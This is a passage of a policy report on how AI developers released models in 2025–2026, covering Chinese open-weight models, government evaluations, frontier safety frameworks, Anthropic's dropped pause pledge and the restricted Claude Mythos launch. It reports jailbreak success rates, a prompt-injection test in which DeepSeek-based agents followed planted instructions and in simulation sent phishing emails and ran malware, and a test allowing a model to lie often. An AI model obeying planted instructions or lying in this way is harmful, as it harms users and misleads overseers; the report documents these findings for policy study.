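| Moonshot | Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K3 in July 2026 | Modified MIT for K2 | K3 ran as a service for 11 days before the planned date for its weights |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 in August 2026, GLM-5.4 in November | MIT for GLM-4.5 | A security review of GLM-5.3 |
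| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B in April 2025, MiMo-V2-Flash that December | MIT | Nothing |

The MIT licence, like Apache 2.0, allows almost any use. Moonshot's modified version adds only the requirement that very large commercial products display the name Kimi K2. These terms are looser than Meta's terms for Llama or Muse Spark Open.

DeepSeek has averaged one release every eight weeks since V3, and most have been small steps. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that every model between V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026 used the same basic design. This is close to the rhythm OpenAI recommends, but because others can run the open weights themselves, DeepSeek can learn only from the people who use its own app and API.

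Alibaba is the main exception. Transpacifica wrote that Alibaba kept its top model proprietary "for the first time" in spring 2026, but the company had already released Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max without weights in 2025. Alibaba opens smaller models and sells the largest, much as Mistral did in 2024. It again launched a flagship without weights in November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

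### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and reported results close to those of o1, whose weights and reasoning OpenAI kept private. DeepSeek published R1's weights, six smaller models trained on its output, and a paper describing the method. It also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. A week later, the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

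The paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, said very little about safety. In the last stage of training, the team rewarded R1 for being harmless as well as helpful, and checked both its reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. The paper gave no safety test results. Its only numbers connected with safety were scores on a test of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, and the team wrote that it would have scored over 70% without safety training, which had made it refuse some questions. The team did not specify which ones, but some may have been political, since Chinese regulators expect chatbots to decline certain political questions.

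Within two weeks, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran the missing safety tests on R1. They tried an automated attack with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. All 50 succeeded, compared with 26% on an early version of o1. Fifty requests is a small sample, but a model that blocks none of them has weak defences. The researchers could run the test cheaply because R1's weights were public, which is the benefit that Zuckerberg and Mensch claim for openness.

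DeepSeek's own safety tests appeared on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper after peer review. The reviewers had asked for more about safety, and the team added a report to the supplementary material with results from six public benchmarks, the company's own questions, tests in 50 languages and attempts to get around the model's refusals. The team rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when a separate filter checked the conversation. DeepSeek runs such a filter on its own service, but people who download the weights would have to build their own.

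The *Nature* version also warned that an attacker could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that retraining could remove the model's protections. But the tests mostly measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, not how much those answers would help an attacker, which Meta's uplift studies had tried to measure. Peer review improved the public record, but the tests came almost eight months after the release, too late to affect the decision to publish the model. By then, people had downloaded R1 more than ten million times.

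### DeepSeek V4, from preview to release

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, as a preview on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek put both on Hugging Face under the MIT licence the same day.

On 29 June DeepSeek said the official version of V4 would follow in mid-July, with higher API prices at busy times, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). In July it gave some users the new version early. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4「满血版」曝光了！最快明天发布* relayed a tip that users could identify the new model by its reasoning, which tended to begin with "I'm" or "I'll" rather than the old model's "Let me". One developer's early opinion was that the new version came close to the best American models at coding, while others saw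 little difference between Pro and Flash.

The official V4-Pro came out on 13 August, about a month late and 16 weeks after the preview. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported that it was much better at acting as an agent, which means carrying out tasks with software tools.

DeepSeek released V4 in stages, but in an order that does little for safety. It published the weights of a preview model in April and tried an improved version on selected users later. A developer that wants to catch problems early would try the model on a few users first, then offer it through an API, and publish the weights last. DeepSeek's use of the word "preview" led people to expect a better model, but the company had no way to withdraw the weights it had already published.

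Moonshot came closer to the cautious order with Kimi K3, launching it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planning to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies. They found K3 well behind the newest American models at hacking. But its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or helping with attacks, The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Eleven days is long enough for outsiders to find such a weakness, but probably not for a developer to retrain and retest the model.

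### The American evaluations

The American body in that study, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards institute. It had published its first major evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

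V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, scored below the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American models. In a simulation, the R1 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

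In February 2025, after several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. NIST's later announcement is open to the same complaint. It described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and quoted the commerce secretary as saying that it showed relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the measures also favoured that conclusion. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. A company whose chatbot has to satisfy Chinese censors is unlikely to do well on that test.

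The framing doesn't account for the jailbreak results, though. Cisco had found the same weakness in the original R1, and DeepSeek acknowledged it in *Nature* two weeks before CAISI published. CAISI has also reported findings in DeepSeek's favour. In 2026 it found V4-Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had said that an American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.

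### How far open models trail closed ones

DeepSeek wrote in April 2026 that its models trail the frontier by about three to six months, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. CAISI tested V4-Pro the same month and estimated the gap at about eight months.

CAISI estimated the gap by assigning each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each benchmark task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

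V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4-Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
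| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro nearly kept up on well-known tests of mathematics and science, but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI had never published, and on private puzzles. Developers may train on material that resembles famous tests, deliberately or not, so hidden tests are usually a better guide. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. The hacking score is less certain, because CAISI estimated it from only some of the challenges.

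An eight-month gap is consistent with the research group Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If that continues, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as a leading closed one well within a year of the closed model's launch. A closed developer's safeguards therefore give people time to prepare for an ability, but don't permanently prevent it from becoming widely available. These estimates compare models that the public can use, so the gap to the best unreleased models is larger.

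Models that lag behind the frontier can still be useful to criminals. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### The labs' reasons for openness

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company releases its models openly in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. He said a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning, and that openness helps attract one because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He described open source as more cultural than commercial.

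Moonshot's reasons were more practical. Justin Wong, an engineer there, wrote after the release of K2 that a closed model would have received far less attention. He added that outside programmers had adapted K2 to new hardware within a day, which his small team could not have done. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that wider use of open models brings the company's cloud business customers for computing power.

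Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A company short of chips has trouble serving millions of customers itself, but open weights let others run its models on their own machines. The shortage also affects how often these companies can release models. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected its six-month interval between major models to stretch to a year or more if it lost access to foreign data centres. Zhipu's next flagship was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing rivals from training on their models' answers. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from such training.

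The Chinese government has also encouraged openness. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the world should encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi's next point was about making AI secure and controllable, and argues that the government insists on both aims but has not decided how to balance them.

None of these reasons is one of OpenAI's. Wong's point about outside programmers comes closest to OpenAI's reason of learning from use, but the benefit to Moonshot was free engineering work.

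### Safety commitments

Chinese companies have signed several safety commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, joined later. Signatories promised to publish rules for deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release. In December 2025 METR, an American research group, compared the 12 policies that companies had published by then, none of which came from a Chinese company.

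In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. DeepSeek published R1 a month later without any safety results.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and lower "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models against the framework and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. Chinese researchers therefore do study the dangers that the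 official question banks leave out, but the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

According to Ding and Anderson, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. In November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing hacking material from training a good compromise but "not perfect".

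### Chinese law and weights published abroad

The filing rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face is not obviously offering such a service, so it seems not to need to file. DeepSeek does have to file for its own chatbot in China, and a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek's weights has to file or register its product. A foreign company serving foreign users doesn't have to do either. The content tests therefore affect the weights that foreigners download only because developers usually train one model for both markets.

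The Interim Measures don't mention weights, so it is unclear whether a developer is providing a service when it posts weights on a Chinese site that the public can use. It is also unclear how much a company can retrain a filed model before officials should treat it as a new one.

Export law may soon matter more. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights or core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

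- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on some public measure.

No released Chinese model comes near the first threshold; the largest training runs reached about a fifth of it. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceed the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The last condition is so broad that it could cover most leading Chinese models.

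The draft would still allow open release. China's Ministry of Commerce said that open-source releases would get automatic licences, issued almost as soon as a company applies, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Access through an API, app or website would not count as an export. As ChinaTalk points out, the public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, which a cautious regulator would want to avoid.

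A temporary duty to register exports took effect at once. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists licensing a model's weights for use abroad as an example of what companies must register. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. The account also said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). The registrations suggest that publishing weights counts as an export, but the duty's scope was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

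The proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code is harder to interpret. It would cover technology that meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. That might include a general model that is good at programming, and an automatic licence would not help if the export were prohibited. Companies that reduce a model's hacking abilities before publishing it may be trying to keep it outside the ban.

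In July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article linked the talks partly to concern about American models such as Claude Mythos. Zhipu still published GLM-5.3 the following month. Alibaba's closed flagship in November might reflect official pressure, but the company had been keeping some of its best models closed for commercial reasons since early 2025.

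## Written release rules and published safety reports, 2023 to 2026

China's chatbot standard mainly tests for prohibited content. American developers wrote their own rules to address the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, specify the safeguards a developer must have before releasing a model with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. None of the four frameworks limits how much more capable a new model may be than the last one released to the public.

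### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a good example of how a framework works. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as newer chatbots come out. The decision then goes through five steps:

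1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, since an attacker might get past the refusals. The questions cover every stage of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, including how to fix failed laboratory work.
2. Staff compare the results with scores they chose beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the threshold.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.
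4. If the model is High, staff list the ways its release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each one, and how well those safeguards work.
5. The committee recommends release, further tests or different terms, such as access for trusted users only. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that a low score on an automated test can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish one. A model might answer every question about growing a virus and still be little help to a beginner whose culture keeps dying. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as High because it could not rule that level out.

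It first did so for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Reaching the threshold led OpenAI to add automated monitors for dangerous biological content, but it still released the agent to paying subscribers.

### Small steps or sufficient safeguards

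| Framework | When the developer tests | What it needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | The safeguards for the model's safety level |
| Google DeepMind, 2024–2025 | At first, aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning | A case for the model's safety that a company body accepts |
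| Meta, 2025 | During development and before release | Risk reduced to "moderate" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Before releasing any frontier model, and before updates that might reach a threshold | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to move in small steps between internal tests, not between public releases. A developer following Anthropic's rule could multiply its effective compute (the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) by 64, test at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting level, and release only the final model to the public.

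OpenAI's framework makes frequent small updates slightly easier but doesn't require them. A minor update needs a fresh assessment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, for instance because the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly.

OpenAI also acknowledges a limit to its argument for learning from use. In a footnote, it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe risk may require safeguards against harms that have never happened. For example, a company would need safeguards against an AI-assisted pandemic before the first one occurred.

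Anthropic moved closer to a rule about pace in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said in October that rules on releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Such a rule would slow how quickly one model follows another inside the company, but it would not require Anthropic to release any of them, so the public could still face a large jump between released models.

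### When a rival releases without safeguards

Anthropic (2023) ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, except in an emergency in which a bad actor was scaling up dangerously fast. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* described this exception as narrow.

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. It said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

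OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. To weaken its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little unless others adopt them too. Meta includes a comparison with other systems in its definition of the most dangerous level, which applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

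The argument for these clauses is that an attacker will choose the least protected of several equally capable models. If one of them answers every request, strict filters on the others barely hinder the attacker, but they still block some biologists with legitimate questions. A company could then relax its filters with little loss of safety.

But two models are rarely equal in every respect that matters to an attacker. Attackers also don't always choose the least protected tool, as OpenAI found when state-backed hackers used its own closed models. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival also sets a very low minimum standard. If several companies have similar clauses, one careless developer could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards almost to its level.

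Open weights could also turn OpenAI's emergency provision for relaxing its rules into a routine one. The best Chinese open model is only about eight months behind the frontier, so a rival model without comparable safeguards might exist within a year of almost any new capability. The remaining protection would be OpenAI's own judgement that relaxing the rules adds no meaningful risk. OpenAI would at least have to tell the public that it was relaxing them, so outsiders could dispute that judgement.

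### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter measures at each higher level.

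On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This duty depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

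| Competitors' position | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | Match their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| At least one is close behind and careless | No required delay |

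The last row follows from the gap between the other two, and it describes the race that Amodei said he feared in 2022. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. But the rewrite left in place its existing protections against ordinary biological misuse, and Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen them whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, an American research organisation,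 that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

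This reasoning is flawed because a promise to pause only matters when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most obvious reason is the risk of falling behind rivals. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and made the promise anyway. Its change also gives other companies a reason to keep going, which worsens the problem the change was meant to address. Vague thresholds are a difficulty, but Anthropic could have treated uncertain cases as dangerous, as it did when it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025.

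Anthropic had missed some commitments under the old policy and loosened others. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year, including tests that finished three days late or left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability. The company responded partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, shortly before the third level took effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It had also promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, but in February 2026 it described its higher levels as still "largely undefined".

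In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological safeguards. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the Risk Reports informative but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a less willing company couldn't game.

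A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where the rules did not require it. On 30 November 2026 the company delayed early training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

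The delay is evidence that Anthropic was still willing to wait after dropping the pledge. The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, which is some evidence against the claim that waiting alone is ruinous. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and decides when it has done enough. The new policy probably describes more honestly how the company would behave in a race, but it gives outsiders much less to hold the company to.

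### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI were among the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, assess their most advanced models before release, and explain how they would stay below the thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Even so, the promise to hold back such a model is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 statement that it can't commit alone to the safeguards it considers necessary.

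By December 2025 ten of the sixteen had published a framework. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were among those that had not.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework, judge that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and send regulators a report on the model. The company can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one. The public may get only a summary.

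The code also treats staged release as a possible safeguard. Its examples include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and initially holding back the weights. These measures gradually widen access to a single model, so the code doesn't require developers to increase capability in small steps either.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

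OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the EU code and a California law that took effect in January 2026. It keeps its own rules, which are sometimes stricter, in a separate *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one framework for the law and another "for real". A company could reasonably want its own rules to be stricter than the law, but regulators can enforce only the legal requirements.

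### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the short report on a model's tests and risks. Within days anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google told the technology news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

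The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a much fuller technical report in June, when it declared the model generally available. In that report, Google disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the dangerous level itself.

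Google's explanation is weak for a free app, though it would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, because a model's potential for harm depends on what it can do and who can use it, not on what the developer calls the release. Google had used the same argument for Bard in 2023, when a manager said that its usual reviews did not normally apply to demos. That year it also promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied.

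Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the results on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Grok 4 had beaten human experts on tests of troubleshooting biology experiments.

xAI published its final framework the same day, more than three months after its own deadline. Some of its limits concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. One requires Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and another requires it to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A model could lie often and still meet the second limit. xAI has since become more punctual, and it published its model card for Grok 4.1 when it released the model in November 2025.

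xAI has been slower to publish weights. It released those of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after announcing the model, and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after launch. Musk said he planned to open each model once its successor was stable, and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Like Meta's six-month wait with Muse Spark, these delays leave time to observe misuse before the weights are public. But xAI tied its schedule to the stability of the next model and set no safety condition for opening the old one.

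### Scores for transparency and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. Each yes earns one point. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed many of the questions.

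The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Independent experts review the evidence and grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them.

| Company | Transparency (out of 100), December 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 |
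|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D (1.02) |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.98) |
| Mistral | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI | 14 | D (1.17) |

DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had all published the weights of major models, yet they scored below the three leading closed developers on transparency. Outsiders can run and test an open model without learning how the company trained it or what risks it found. But IBM also publishes weights and scored 95, so a company can publish weights and still score well on transparency.

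The safety grades depend more on judgement, and companies earn some credit for documentation. xAI did slightly better than Meta despite its late report on Grok 4. Neither index measures how gradually a company releases its models, so a developer could earn top marks on both while releasing a model far more capable than its previous one.

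## Access limited to vetted users in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in software. Two months later, Anthropic released a version to the public that blocks risky requests, and kept a version without those blocks for users it had vetted. OpenAI and Google also began some launches that year with a small group of customers. OpenAI did so once at the American government's request.

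### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Anthropic tested whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6, then about two months old, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also said the new model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

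Willison (2026) checked one of these claims in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic had described a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let an attacker crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison found the fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records, and the code around it was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who said that bug reports written with AI had recently gone from mostly worthless to mostly good, though they were not talking about Mythos in particular.

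Anthropic gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, which it said aimed to give defenders "a head start". The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

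Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability, which could be used to attack software as well as repair it. A footnote adds that the restriction was not required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the release rules it had spent two and a half years writing and revising. Under that policy Anthropic had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it judged the risk of catastrophe low in each area. The policy did not cover hacking, the main reason for Anthropic's most visible decision to withhold a model.

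Anthropic's reason for restricting access had also changed. Amodei said the company held back Claude in 2022 for fear of a race, but in 2026 it feared what users would do with the model. It publicly described the model's abilities, which a company mainly worried about a race would be unlikely to do. It was also now waiting for better safeguards before release, rather than for other companies to catch up.

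GPT-2 is a closer precedent. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 out of general caution because it did not know what such a model might do, while Anthropic knew that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack almost any software. The comparison is fair, and it explains why outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims within a day, whereas nobody in 2019 could have checked whether GPT-2 would flood the internet with fake news.

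Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous than Mythos if the safeguards failed. This closely resembles OpenAI's argument for learning from use, except that Anthropic wanted to learn about the safeguards before releasing the model that needed them. However, attackers have less reason to break the safeguards on a weaker model, so if nobody breaks them, that could mean either that they are strong or that few people tried.

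### One model in two versions

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, and said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

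The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. In the earlier post Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and a week later it settled for strong ones that would block a lot of harmless requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When someone sends Fable a request, it goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the conversation for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival model.
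2. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers, about as well as Mythos would.
3. If they flag something, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

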